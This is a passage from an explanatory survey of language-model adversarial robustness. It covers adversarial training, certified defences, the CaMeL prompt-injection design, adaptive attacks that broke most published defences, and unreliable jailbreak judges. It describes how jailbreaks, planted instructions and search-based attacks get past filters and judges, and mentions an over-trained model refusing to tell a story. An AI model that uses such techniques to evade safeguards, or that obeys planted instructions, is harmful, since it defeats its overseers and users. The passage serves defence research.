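Other researchers attack the activations deeper in the network, which is called latent adversarial training. Stephen Casper and colleagues and Abhay Sheshadri and colleagues both published versions in 2024. Let $H_l(x)$ be the activations that a model computes for a text $x$ at layer $l$, and let $f_\theta(x;\tilde{H})$ be its output when an attacker replaces them with $\tilde{H}$. For a classifier, the objective is

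$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[L\big(f_\theta(x),y\big)+\lambda\max_{\|\tilde{H}-H_l(x)\|\le\varepsilon}L\big(f_\theta(x;\tilde{H}),y\big)\Big].$$

The first term preserves accuracy on unaltered texts, the second trains the model against the attack, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. Changes to activations might correspond to changes in meaning that no small change to the embeddings would produce, but there is still no guarantee that any text produces those activation changes.

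Attacking activations takes much less computation than searching over tokens, but it still accounts for about two-thirds of the computation used in training. He, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates*, reduce this computation in two ways. They run the attack on a smaller copy of the model, made by removing a quarter of the neurons from some of its components, and use the resulting changes to train the full model. They also keep the original weights fixed and train only a correction to the activations of the last tokens in the text. The correction has about 0.01% as many parameters as the model.

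The table shows their results for Llama 3.1 8B as a classifier of film reviews, with GCG adding a suffix to each review.

| Training | Accuracy, unaltered reviews | GCG success | Trillions of operations per training step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 98% | 97% | not given |
| R2D2 | 100% | 58% | 3,750 |
| Embedding attacks | 98% | 8% | 185 |
| Activation attacks | 95% | 2% | 167 |
| Cheaper activation attacks | 98% | 15% | 140 |

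Across three models, the lower-compute method used 29.6% less computation per step than ordinary latent training, but it produced a less robust model in every case. On Qwen 2.5 3B, even suffixes of random tokens succeeded 38% of the time, compared with 6% after ordinary latent training.

The choice of neurons to remove was critical. When the researchers kept those with the most influence on the loss, GCG succeeded 33% of the time on a smaller model, Pythia 1.4B. When they removed the same number at random, GCG succeeded 95% of the time, because attacks on the damaged copy no longer worked on the full model, so training on them did little to protect it.

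The experiments cover only classifiers, for which a wrong answer is easy to define and refusing isn't an option. They therefore can't show how the training method that uses less compute would affect a chat model's refusals.

### Does a bigger model help?

In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) tested whether size alone makes a model robust. They turned Pythia models with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters, and several Qwen2.5 models, into classifiers for up to six tasks, then attacked them by adding suffixes to the inputs.

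Without adversarial training, the effect of size depended on the task. On film reviews, GCG succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam, a model with over 50 times as many parameters as another was easier to attack. When the task was to identify the longer of two words, size made no difference.

The researchers also tested Qwen2.5 chat models on harmful requests, and the larger models were consistently more robust. These models had received safety training, so the larger ones may have been more robust because they learned better from it, rather than because of size itself.

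Adversarial training had a much clearer effect. In each round, Howe and colleagues attacked the current model, added 200 successful or attempted attacks to a growing pool, and trained on a mixture of attacked and ordinary texts. On several tasks, five rounds cut the attack's success rate from above 90% to below 20%, and further rounds brought it below 5% for every model size. Accuracy on ordinary texts mostly stayed the same or improved, unlike the accuracy of robust image classifiers. Larger models needed fewer rounds but more computation in total.

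The protection also held against BEAST, a weaker attack that adds a longer suffix. When the researchers moved the attack string to a point 90% of the way through the text, large models kept most of their robustness and small ones kept less. When they moved it to the beginning, training on suffixes did not reliably protect any model. Jia and Liang's reading model failed in a similar way in 2017, when they moved their added sentence from the end of the paragraph to the start.

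Howe and colleagues then compared what each side gains from more computation. For a model of a given size, let $D$ be the computation spent on adversarial training and $A$ the computation an attacker needs for a 2% success rate. On a graph with logarithmic scales, their results roughly follow a straight line, which means that

$$A\propto D^{\,s},\qquad s<1 .$$

If $s$ were 0.5, for example, four times as much training would only double the compute an attacker needs. For a model of fixed size, the attacker therefore gains when both sides double their compute. But larger models started from a better position, and if that trend continued, attacking a large enough model would take more compute than defending it. This extrapolation from classifiers with at most 12 billion parameters and one family of attacks is weak evidence about the chat models of 2026.

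### Does longer reasoning help?

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and developers can let them write more. The extra steps might help against attacks, because a model that uses them to check a request against its rules may detect a trick it would otherwise miss.

*Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of more reasoning on the robustness of two early OpenAI reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini. The models had no adversarial training for the tasks and weren't told what kind of attack to expect. More reasoning made them more robust to a variety of attacks, and in many cases the attack success rate tended towards zero. There were important exceptions, including settings where extra reasoning didn't help, and the paper also reports new attacks aimed at the reasoning itself.

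Smaller open models, including DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3, also become more robust when they reason for longer, according to Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* But the result reverses if the attacker can read the reasoning. This may be because longer reasoning has more chances to reveal something forbidden. If each sentence has a 0.1% chance of doing so, the chance that at least one does is about 10% in 100 sentences and 63% in 1,000, even if the final answer is a refusal. Hiding the reasoning isn't a complete solution, because attackers may be able to extract it, and a model that uses tools while it reasons can do harm before it answers.

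*Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) proposes that extra reasoning adds more robustness to models that are already robust. If this is right, reasoning makes adversarial training more valuable but can't replace it. Refusals of harmless requests also matter, because longer reasoning could increase them while lowering the attack success rate. R2D2 had a GCG success rate of zero but refused a request to tell a story.

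### Proving that no word swap works

When a model is trained to be robust, the only evidence of its robustness is that known attacks fail. Proving robustness requires bounding the model's output for every text in the perturbation set, including texts that no attack has tried.

One method, called interval bound propagation, works with ranges instead of single numbers. Suppose a classifier adds up one number for each word in a review and rates the review positive if the total is above zero. In the review "superb funny film", "superb" and its permitted synonyms contribute between 1.2 and 2.0, "funny" and its synonyms between −0.3 and 0.9, and "film" and its synonyms between −0.2 and 0.1. The lowest possible total is

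$$1.2-0.3-0.2=0.7 ,$$

so no combination of synonyms can make the classifier rate the review negative.

In 2019 Robin Jia and colleagues applied this method to neural networks. For each word, a program records the lowest and highest value that each number in the embedding takes across the word and its permitted substitutes. It then calculates the range of every number in the next layer, and so on up to the output. With 20 words and 10 substitutes for each, the program needs only 220 embeddings to cover all $6.7\times10^{20}$ versions of the sentence.

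However, the ranges also include combinations of numbers that no permitted word has. In the toy classifier from the discussion of HotFlip, "good" has the embedding $(1,1)$, "flawless" has $(-1,-1)$, and the score is the product of the two numbers, so both words score 1. Suppose "flawless" is the only permitted substitute for "good". Each number then ranges from −1 to 1, and so does their product. The method therefore can't rule out a negative score, even though both words score 1.

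Jia's team dealt with this by training networks to keep the ranges narrow. Their networks labelled 75% of film reviews correctly under attack, compared with 8% for ordinary networks and 35% for networks trained on reviews with random substitutions. The guarantee still depends on the quality of the list of substitutes, and lists of synonyms often include words that change the meaning.

The ranges also tend to widen with each layer, which makes the method hard to use on today's large models. Schwinn and colleagues point out that most certification methods either don't scale or add a lot of computation, and that even for images they leave a large gap between what researchers can prove and what attacks can achieve.

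### Proof by voting

Randomised smoothing avoids the problem of model size because it doesn't require analysing the model's internals. Jeremy Cohen and colleagues developed the best-known version for images in 2019. The system makes many copies of an input, adds random noise to each, classifies them all, and returns the most common label. If that label leads by a large enough margin, a small change to the input can't change the result.

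For text, the noise can consist of hiding tokens. Suppose a system makes 1,000 copies of a request, hiding each token with a probability of 80%, and a safety detector classifies 950 of the copies as harmful. If an attacker changes one token, that token will be hidden in about 800 copies, which look the same as before. At worst, the detector changes its classification of all the other 200 or so, leaving about 750 votes for "harmful".

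| Tokens changed | Copies that hide every change | Copies that show a change | Votes for "harmful" at worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 0 | 950 |
| 1 | 800 | 200 | 750 |
| 2 | 640 | 360 | 590 |
| 3 | 512 | 488 | 462 |

If the system goes by the majority, no change to two tokens can get this request past it. With three changes, the proof fails, though an attack might too. In general, if the system hides each token with probability $\beta$, the detector flags a share $p$ of the copies, and the attacker replaces $d$ tokens, the share it flags under attack is at least

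$$p-(1-\beta^{d}).$$

These are expected numbers, so a real certificate also has to allow for chance in the sampling.

### How many tokens can a proof cover?

*Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) calculates such guarantees for safety detectors built from language models, using 50 short harmful requests. With GPT-4o as the detector, the verdict was guaranteed to withstand changes to 2.02 tokens on average when the noise replaced tokens with random ones, and 2.00 when it hid them. With the smaller Llama 3 8B, the figures were 1.54 and 1.82.

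Even these guarantees required a very cautious system, which treats a request as harmful if the detector would flag at least 4.6 in every 100,000 noisy copies of it. The noise affected only 10% of tokens. If the system hides tokens at that rate, four changed tokens are all hidden in only 1 copy in 10,000, so a majority vote could never give a guarantee. Raising the threshold to 10% or 50% reduced the average guarantee to zero tokens in the six cases checked.

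Such a low threshold could cause many needless refusals, because the system would refuse a harmless request if the detector flagged only about one in 22,000 of its noisy copies. Chen and colleagues chose the threshold using harmless prompts from a standard test, but they note that this doesn't provide an independent estimate of how often the system would flag harmless requests in general. They also used a million noisy copies of each request, which would take far too much computation for a chat service.

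In a separate test, the first ten tokens of a request were fixed, while the rest and some added padding could change. The guarantee for Llama 3 8B rose to 6.41 tokens with random replacements. This guarantee covers replacements within that region, but not a suffix of any length. The attacks in the same study added 20 tokens.

Better mathematics can't extend the guarantee for short requests much further. A harmful request may depend on only two words, such as an action and its target. An attacker who changes both has written a different request, which the detector may be right to pass. Chen and colleagues estimated by hand that an attacker could change an average of 2.12 tokens before the harmful meaning might disappear. Their guarantee for GPT-4o almost reaches this limit.

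The guarantee has more room to improve on longer texts. When the researchers repeated each request five times, their estimate of the limit rose to 14.60 tokens, but the guarantee for Llama 3 8B rose only to 6.62. Much of this gap arises because the noise treats every token alike, so it sometimes hides the words that make the request harmful.

### An attacker who can write anything

A guarantee against replacing up to two tokens covers only a tiny fraction of the texts an attacker could write. With a vocabulary of about 50,000, a 20-token request has roughly $5\times10^{11}$ versions with at most two tokens replaced, out of about $10^{94}$ texts of that length. Most of the $10^{94}$ are nonsense, but they include every way of asking for the same thing in 20 tokens, and an attacker can also write a longer text.

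The proof also starts from a particular request that the detector already flags. An attacker who rewords the request may change every token, and the proof for the old wording doesn't apply to the new one. The system could calculate a guarantee for the new wording, but if the detector classifies that wording as harmless, the guarantee would only show that the mistake is stable.

One could certify the model's answer instead of the request. Chen and colleagues consider proving that a model won't begin with "sure", the opening that many automated attacks aim for, but an attacker can aim for a different opening. They also describe a proof that the whole answer is safe, which would need a perfectly reliable judge of safety. Rando and colleagues see little hope of principled defences for language models as long as nobody can define the attacker's goal or limit the attacker's options. None of the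 defences they list, including adversarial training in text or in activations, provides security that anyone can calculate.

### Guarantees about the system

For prompt injection, developers can get a guarantee without proving anything about the model. The attacker wants the assistant to take some action, such as forwarding an email, and ordinary software can control which actions the assistant is able to take. Developers can design that software on the assumption that an attacker has already fooled the model.

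In CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, one language model reads only the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out. A second model extracts information from untrusted material, such as emails and web pages, but it can't use any tools or change the program. If the user asks for a summary of the day's email, the program has steps for reading and summarising messages but none for sending them. An instruction in one of those messages to forward the inbox may affect what the second model extracts, but it can't add a step that sends email.

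Even when the program is fixed in advance, an attacker can interfere if its steps depend on untrusted information. For example, if the user asks the assistant to send a report to the address in the meeting notes, an attacker who can edit the notes can insert a different address. CaMeL therefore records where each piece of information came from and who may see it, and checks these records against a set of rules before every action. A rule could allow the assistant to send a document only to people who already have access to it, which would stop it from sending the report to the attacker's address.

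The guarantee is that no text from an untrusted source can cause an action that the rules forbid. It holds however the attacker words the text, so it needs no perturbation set. But it depends on correct software and suitable rules. Rules that are too strict block useful work, and users asked to approve every doubtful action may start approving without looking.

Debenedetti's team tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a set of tasks for assistants that use simulated services such as email and banking. CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks with its guarantee in place, compared with 84% for the same kind of assistant without the defence. Some tasks are hard to do with CaMeL because the assistant can't plan its steps until it has read the untrusted material. To act on an email that reads "please do the things on this list", the assistant has to take instructions from the email, which CaMeL is designed to prevent.

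CaMeL's guarantee covers actions, not the accuracy of what the user reads. Planted text can still make an email summary wrong. The method also does not carry over to jailbreaks, where the user is the attacker and the harm is usually in the text of the answer. CaMeL treats the user's request as trusted and has no rule for deciding which answers are harmful.

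## Why have published robustness results so often been wrong?

Few defences come with a guarantee like CaMeL's. The evidence for the rest is usually that their developers tried to break them and failed, and stronger attacks have broken many published defences.

### Defences that hid the gradient

A defence for image classifiers can stop PGD and other gradient-based attacks by making the gradient useless, without reducing the number of adversarial images in the perturbation set. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from that year's ICLR, a machine-learning conference, whose developers had claimed robustness against attackers with full access to the model. Seven of them relied on this effect.

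For example, suppose a defence rounds every pixel value to the nearest multiple of 0.05 before passing the picture to the linear cat classifier described earlier. Values of 0.61 and 0.611 both become 0.60, so a tiny change to the pixel has no effect on the score, and the gradient is zero almost everywhere. PGD moves each value according to the sign of its gradient, so a zero gradient leaves the value unchanged. The developer therefore measures the same accuracy with the attack as without it.

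An attacker who knows about the rounding can compute the gradient as if that step weren't there. Suppose the attacker follows this gradient and raises a value of 0.61 by the permitted 8/255, or about 0.031. The result, 0.641, rounds to 0.65 instead of 0.60. If the values are spread evenly, about 63% of them move by a full 0.05 after rounding and the rest don't move, so the average shift is still 0.031 and the score still changes by about 4.7. The defence has stopped PGD without making the classifier any more robust.

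*Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, describes three ways to hide a gradient. In the first, the gradient is missing or wrong, as happens with rounding. In the second, the defence randomly alters the image or the network before each classification, so the gradient from one run is a poor guide to the next. In the third, the network's output is fed back in as input several times, which makes the gradient extremely small or extremely large. Athalye and colleagues developed a technique against each kind, such as averaging the gradient over many runs to deal with randomness.

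Defences that hide gradients often show signs of it. According to *Defense Through Diverse Directions* (2020), one strong sign is that black-box attacks succeed where white-box attacks fail. A white-box attacker knows everything a black-box attacker knows, so it should never do worse. Researchers began to use five such signs as a checklist and to treat a defence that showed none of them as sound. But Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) point out in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that some defences hide gradients without showing these signs, so passing the checklist doesn't prove that a defence is sound.

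The better test is an adaptive attack, one designed with knowledge of the defence. After 2018 many developers tried to include one, but their attempts often fell short. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues broke 13 defences from leading conferences, even though the developers had tried to test them adaptively. No single strategy would have worked against all 13, and they concluded that adaptive attacks can't be automated, because each one needs careful adjustment to the defence.

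### A standard test for images

*Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020) introduced AutoAttack, an automatic test that works well for a large class of image-classifier defences. It combines four attacks. Two are versions of PGD that need no manual settings. The third, FAB, looks for the smallest change that alters the label, and the fourth, Square Attack, doesn't use gradients. Their settings stay the same for every model and dataset, so a developer can't weaken the test by choosing them badly.

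Using a variety of attacks matters because some of them fail badly on particular classifiers, although at least one always worked in the paper's tests. Attacks with similar success rates also tend to succeed on different sets of images. If two attacks each change the classifier's answer on 40 of 100 images, and 25 of those images are the same, together they succeed on 55.

The RobustBench leaderboard used AutoAttack on more than 120 models, according to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022). The leaderboard excludes the kinds of defence most likely to need a specialised attack, such as randomised ones, so the success of an automatic test there is consistent with the findings of Tramèr's team.

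AI agents might eventually write those specialised attacks. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) tested whether agents could break defences for image classifiers. The best combination of agents broke 87% of defences written as homework-style exercises, but only 37% of real ones. Claude Opus 4 broke 30% of the real defences and the older Claude Sonnet 3.5 broke 13%, although the two did almost equally well on the exercises. Newer models would probably do better.

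### Why text has no equivalent

AutoAttack can run unattended because every classifier on the RobustBench leaderboard has the same definition of failure and a fixed limit on the attacker's changes, and each has a gradient that leads to good attacks. Chat models have none of these. *JailbreakBench* (2024) cites RobustBench as a standard benchmark, but notes that there is no agreed standard for what counts as a valid jailbreak.

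Researchers had no agreed test, so they made their own. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) gives examples of how much these tests differed. Some studies counted an attack as successful if the answer began with an exact phrase, another used a trained classifier, and another had people read the answers. Success rates from these studies therefore aren't directly comparable.

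Researchers also make different assumptions about what the attacker can do. Some jailbreak methods alter the system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions to the model. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) lets attackers control only the user's message in its comparison, because altering the system prompt is less realistic.

The word "adaptive" is ambiguous. *PIPETTE* (2026) explains that machine-learning researchers use it for an attacker who knows the defence, while security researchers use it for one who keeps revising an attack after seeing how the target responds. An attacker can do either without the other, so a paper could truthfully report that its defence withstood an adaptive attack even if the attacker used no knowledge of how the defence worked.

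Published attacks are also often hard to reuse. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) reports difficulty comparing its results with earlier adaptive attacks because few have reproducible implementations. An existing attack that the researchers could run succeeded in 2 of 80 test scenarios, while one of their own succeeded in 6 with a modest budget of 25 queries. In the main test, their strongest attacker with the largest budget succeeded 34% of the time against the most robust model, Gemini 4 Argon.

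### What the usual tests count as success

Researchers do share some sets of test cases. The three best-known sets for jailbreaks consist of harmful requests. For prompt injection, there is AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks that Debenedetti's team used to test CaMeL.

| Test | Contents | An attack succeeds if |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 400 harmful requests | A classifier trained for the purpose decides that the answer carries out the request |
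| JailbreakBench | 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests | A general-purpose language model with written rules decides that the answer is a jailbreak |
| StrongREJECT | 313 harmful requests | The answer gets a high score, from 0 to 1, for being specific and convincing (a refusal gets 0) |
| AgentDojo | 97 user tasks, combined with planted instructions into 629 security cases | A program finds that the assistant has carried out the planted instruction |

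AgentDojo needs no judge model, but researchers can still count success in different ways. In a competition that Nasr and colleagues ran with it, participants had to get the assistant to complete both the planted task and the user's task. In their main results, the researchers counted only the planted task.

A defence should also be judged by whether the assistant still finishes the user's task. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) measures how often the assistant does so under attack. A defence that detects a planted instruction and then abandons the task prevents one harm but still lets the attacker disrupt the user's work.

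A test loses little by using a fixed list of harmful requests if the attacker can choose how to make each one. Its results are much less informative when the attacks are fixed too. According to Nasr and colleagues, developers commonly test their defences on published jailbreaks that worked on earlier models, and many use specific attack examples when they design a defence. The AgentDojo benchmark comes with ready-made injections that existing defences could soon block. The template that Nasr's team used never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini, even without a defence, but an automated search for new injections succeeded in 75% of scenarios.

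### Twelve defences under stronger attack

Nasr's team tested 12 defences against attackers who adapted to them. Three of the defences change the prompt, three train the model on attacks, four filter its inputs or outputs, and two rely on information that the attacker isn't supposed to have. The team used gradients, reinforcement learning (which trains an attacking model on the results of its own attempts), a search in which a language model revises earlier attempts, and human attackers. For each defence, they chose the methods that seemed most likely to work.

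Most of the developers had reported attack success rates near zero for their defences, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. For example, the success rate against Meta SecAlign, a model trained to ignore planted instructions, rose from a reported 2% to 96%.

The table gives results for Gemini 2.5 Pro with no defence and with seven of the defences. The researchers measured attack success on 80 AgentDojo scenarios and counted how many of the 97 user tasks the assistant completed without an attack.

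| Defence | How it works | User tasks completed | Success of ready-made attack | Success of search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 74% | 30% | 100% |
| Spotlighting | Marks which text to trust | 75% | 28% | 99% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request | 73% | 21% | 95% |
| PromptGuard | Filter | 72% | 26% | 94% |
| Model Armor | Filter | 59% | 28% | 90% |
| Protect AI | Filter | 39% | 15% | 90% |
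| MELON | Compares two runs of the assistant | 58% | 0% | 89% |
| PIGuard | Filter | 39% | 0% | 71% |

MELON and PIGuard looked perfect against the ready-made attack, but the search usually got past both. PIGuard held up best of the seven, though the assistant completed only about half as many tasks with it as without it. A filter set to interfere less with ordinary work might also let more attacks through.

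Knowing the defence also helped the attacker against MELON. With Llama 3.3 70B as the model, the search succeeded 76% of the time without that knowledge and 95% of the time with it.

More than 500 people took part in the competition, which offered $20,000 in prizes. In the 29 scenarios that both people and the automated search attempted, at least one person succeeded every time, while the search succeeded in 69%. This comparison favours people, because many of them tried each scenario and the search had only one run. Of the three participants who attempted all 29 scenarios, the best succeeded in 75% and the other two did worse than the search.

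The success rate per submission is harder to interpret. With PromptGuard, 23.8% of submissions against Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded, compared with 9.3% without it. A filter is unlikely to make a model easier to fool, so the difference probably reflects who took part in each challenge and how they attacked. The results from human attackers are therefore better evidence that successful attacks exist than of how much each defence helps.

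Nasr and colleagues left out CaMeL and similar systems because the attacker could not have succeeded in most of the chosen scenarios. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) proposes a way to test defences that control an assistant's actions. In this test, the attacker knows the rules, and the researchers count how often the assistant asks the user for approval. According to the paper, it is still unknown whether such defences would withstand a strong attack designed for them.

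Later tests of other defences have had similar results. JBShield, which examines a model's activations for signs of a jailbreak, had a reported attack success rate of 0% in some settings. In *Revisiting JBShield*, Derya and Sunar (2026) designed an attack that succeeded against it 46.2% of the time on average and 53.4% at most. They then built a replacement, and their best adaptive attack on it succeeded only 7% of the time while using 13 times as much computation. This test was more demanding than the one JBShield's developers had reported, but Derya and Sunar were testing their own defence. The 13 defences that Tramèr's team broke had also undergone adaptive tests by their own developers.

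An average over many scenarios can also hide a serious weakness. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li had language models attack other models over 15 rounds in 21 scenarios. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 had similar overall attack success rates, 8.3% and 11.1%, but in one scenario attacks succeeded 60% of the time against Claude and 7% against GPT-5.4. The ranking of models varied a lot between scenarios, so a benchmark with different scenarios could have ranked them differently. If the researchers had counted only the attacker's first attempt, all the models would have looked almost perfectly robust, with attack success rates of 0% to 1%.

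### Is this computer security or image research?

Nasr and colleagues argue that testing language-model defences has more in common with computer security than with research on adversarial images. Image researchers are used to letting a program such as PGD find the attack. In computer security, people use programs to help them, but the best attacks usually come from someone who has studied a particular system. (Nasr and colleagues published their paper at USENIX Security, a computer-security conference.)

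If Nasr's team is right, passing a standard set of attacks can never be enough to show that a defence is robust. The most a developer can report is that capable people tried hard to break it and failed. The team therefore advises developers to attack their own defences by hand and to release them in a form that others can easily attack. It gave its own attackers plenty of computing power because it wanted to know whether each defence could be broken, rather than how much computation that would take.

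One objection to testing defenses against unlimited attackers is that it reveals little about practical protection, since a defense that such attackers can break may still stop many real attacks. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) distinguishes what is possible for an attacker from what is feasible, and argues that vulnerability is only meaningful relative to realistic budgets and incentives. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* gives competing attack methods the same number of queries, because real attackers pay for access and risk detection if they keep sending suspicious requests. Nasr's team also accepts that filters can be useful against unsophisticated attackers.

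The objection is a good reason not to treat a 95% success rate as a forecast of how often attacks will succeed in use. But it does little to support the near-zero rates that developers had reported. When the search succeeded against the defences in the table, it typically needed between 14 and 46 queries, which an ordinary attacker could easily make.

### When the judge is wrong

Even with a stronger attack, a jailbreak test is unreliable if the judge model misclassifies the answers. One of three problems that Rando and colleagues describe is that many judges count every answer that isn't a refusal as a success for the attacker, even if it is harmless. For example, these judges would count a soup recipe given in response to a request for bomb-making instructions.

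Attacks can also fool judges. In 2025 Li and colleagues found attacks that made judges classify every harmful answer as safe, according to *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026). The third problem arises when a defence includes a filter similar to the judge. The filter blocks the harmful answers that the judge would recognise and lets through those the judge would miss, so the defence can get a nearly perfect score without being effective.

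Automated attacks make such errors worse because they search for whatever scores well. In one of Nasr and colleagues' experiments, the attacking model raised its score in a way that revealed nothing about the defence. The researchers checked all their reported attacks by hand to make sure none had merely exploited the scoring.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* measures how often judges are wrong about the answers of attacked models. The researchers ran five kinds of attack on four open models with up to 32 billion parameters, using 100 requests from HarmBench. One of the attacks was simply to ask repeatedly. The StrongREJECT judge scored the answers, and people then rated 6,642 of those it had scored above 0.5, the cutoff for "harmful". An answer counted as harmful if it at least partly complied with the request, even if the information in it was wrong.

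People rated only 1,437 of these answers, or 22%, as harmful, so most of the apparent jailbreaks in this sample were false alarms. (The paper attaches the percentages to the wrong groups, but it also reports that the most harmless rating was the most common, which supports this reading.)

The researchers then tested four other judges on a selection with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers. On average, the judges did only slightly better than the 50% expected from guessing. HarmBench's own judge was right 45% of the time on Llama 3.1 8B's answers to plain requests and 58% of the time on a larger Gemma model's answers. Combining several judges didn't solve the problem, because sometimes nearly all of them gave the same wrong verdict.

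The "coin flip" in the title applies to difficult cases. One judge had already flagged every answer in the sample, which removed the plain refusals that judges classify easily. Accuracy on all answers would therefore be higher. But a success rate counts flagged answers, so errors among them matter a great deal.

False alarms particularly inflate the measured success of attacks that make many attempts. One of the five, Best-of-N, varies a request up to 10,000 times and keeps the answer the judge rates most harmful. Suppose the judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in 1,000, independently each time. If the model gives 10,000 harmless answers, the judge will flag about ten, and the chance that it flags none is less than 1 in 20,000. The test would then record a jailbreak even though the model never gave a harmful answer.

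The researchers corrected for this by multiplying each attack's success rate by the judge's precision, the share of flagged answers that people also considered harmful. In one comparison, Best-of-N had the highest success rate before the correction and the lowest after it.

They also found that judges were right about 70% of the time on the 41 requests that were easiest to judge, and suggested using those requests as a more reliable test. But such a test may leave out subtle harms such as propaganda, which may be harder for a judge to recognise than explicit violence.

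### How judge errors can reverse a ranking

Judge errors can also make the worse of two defences look better. Suppose defence A trains the model to change the subject, and the judge often misclassifies the model's evasive answers as compliance. Defence B uses a filter that resembles the judge, so the judge usually misses the harmful answers that the filter misses.

| | Defence A | Defence B |
|---|---|---|
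| Harmful answers | 80 | 160 |
| Harmful answers that the judge flags | 72 | 40 |
| Harmless answers that the judge flags | 128 | 0 |
| Reported attack success rate | 20% | 4% |
| Rate corrected for precision | 7.2% | 4% |
| True attack success rate | 8% | 16% |

B looks five times as good as A on the reported rates, but it actually lets through twice as many harmful answers. The judge is reasonably accurate overall, classifying 864 of the 1,000 answers correctly under A and 880 under B, but its errors count against A and in favour of B.

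Correcting for precision doesn't restore the right order. For A, 72 of the 200 flagged answers are harmful, so the precision is 36% and the corrected rate is 7.2%, which is close to the true rate. For B, the precision is 100%, so the rate stays at 4%. The correction removes false alarms but can't add the 120 harmful answers the judge missed. *A Coin Flip for Safety* has the same limitation, because people rated only flagged answers.

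To find the harmful answers that the judge missed, researchers would also have to read some of the answers it passed. Under B, 120 of the 960 answers it passed are harmful, so a random sample of 100 would contain about 12 or 13 harmful answers. Under A, 8 of the 800 are harmful, so a random sample of 100 would contain about one.

### Models that change between tests

Even a careful test of a commercial model may be impossible to repeat. Rando and colleagues point out that companies update such models without announcing it, sometimes in response to newly published attacks. Suppose an attack succeeds on 40% of requests in March, and on 15% in June after a team adds a defence. The defence may have caused the drop, or the company may have changed the model. Testing the model with and without the defence on the same day would make the comparison fairer, but another team still couldn't check the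 result once the company had replaced the model.

Companies also put filters and other software around their models. An outside researcher sees only the final answer, and often can't tell whether the model refused or a filter blocked the attack. If a later version stops the same attack, the model may have become more robust, or the company may only have added a filter for that attack.

Researchers can avoid these problems by using open models, whose weights stay the same. *A Coin Flip for Safety* used open models for this reason, and also because companies often suspended the researchers' accounts for submitting harmful requests. But results for open models may not apply to the commercial systems that most people use.

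Publishing the full record of a test helps with part of the problem. Jain and colleagues released 945 transcripts of attacks on commercial models, so others can check the scoring. But an adaptive attack requires access to the system itself, so readers can't tell from the transcripts whether a better attack would have succeeded.

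## Can robustness be expressed as the cost of an attack?

An attacker who may type any text still has to find one that works, which takes attempts, hours, money and skill. Some researchers therefore measure robustness by the effort an attack requires. If $c(a)$ is the cost of an attack $a$, including the search for it, the attacker's best chance of success with a budget $B$ is

$$s(B)=\max_{a:\,c(a)\le B}\Pr[a\text{ succeeds}].$$

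The budget takes the place of $\varepsilon$, the limit on changes to an image. Real attackers can ignore $\varepsilon$, but they all have limited time and money. A developer can also compare the cost of an attack with what the attacker stands to gain. A cost of \$1,000 would deter a spammer who hopes to earn \$100, but not a government.

The cost of a successful attack is only an upper bound on the lowest possible cost, because a better attacker might have succeeded for less. Similarly, a classifier's accuracy under attack is only an upper bound on its true robustness.

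### How much do more attempts help?

A 1% chance of success per attempt becomes 63% over 100 attempts only if the attempts are independent, and attempts on the same request rarely are. Suppose one model answers every harmful request 1% of the time, while another always answers 1% of the requests and refuses the rest. With one attempt per request, an attacker succeeds 1% of the time on both models. With 100 attempts per request, the attacker succeeds on about 63% of requests to the first model but still only 1% to the second.

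Real models fall somewhere in between. Beyer, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models*, repeatedly sampled Llama 3.1 8B's answers to plain harmful requests. At least one answer was harmful for 46% of the requests when they sampled 50 answers per request, and for 65% when they sampled 1,000. If every request had the same chance of success on every attempt, a 46% success rate after 50 attempts would imply a chance of about 1.2% per attempt, and 1,000 attempts would have succeeded on more than 99.99% of requests. They succeeded on only 65%, so some requests must be much harder than others.

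John Hughes and colleagues, who introduced the Best-of-N attack in 2024, found that the share of requests on which it succeeds grows predictably with the number of attempts $N$. The growth roughly follows

$$-\log s(N)\approx aN^{-b},$$

where $a$ and $b$ depend on the model. If the two figures for Llama lay on such a curve, succeeding on 90% of requests would take about 1.3 million attempts on each. Two points can't test the curve, but they show how slowly success may grow once the easy requests are gone. An attacker who changes the prompt after each refusal may do much better.

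### Searching for a better prompt or asking again

Many automated attacks spend nearly all their computation on improving a prompt, then test it with a single answer. In GCG, the search over tokens described earlier, that answer takes less than 0.01% of the computation. Beyer and colleagues, whose work at the Technical University of Munich had German public funding, asked how an attacker should divide a fixed budget between searching and sampling. If step $t$ of the search costs $C_t^{\text{opt}}$ and the attacker then samples $n_t$ answers, the total must satisfy

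$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big(C_t^{\text{opt}}+\sum_{k=1}^{n_t}C_{t,k}^{\text{sample}}\Big)\le B .$$

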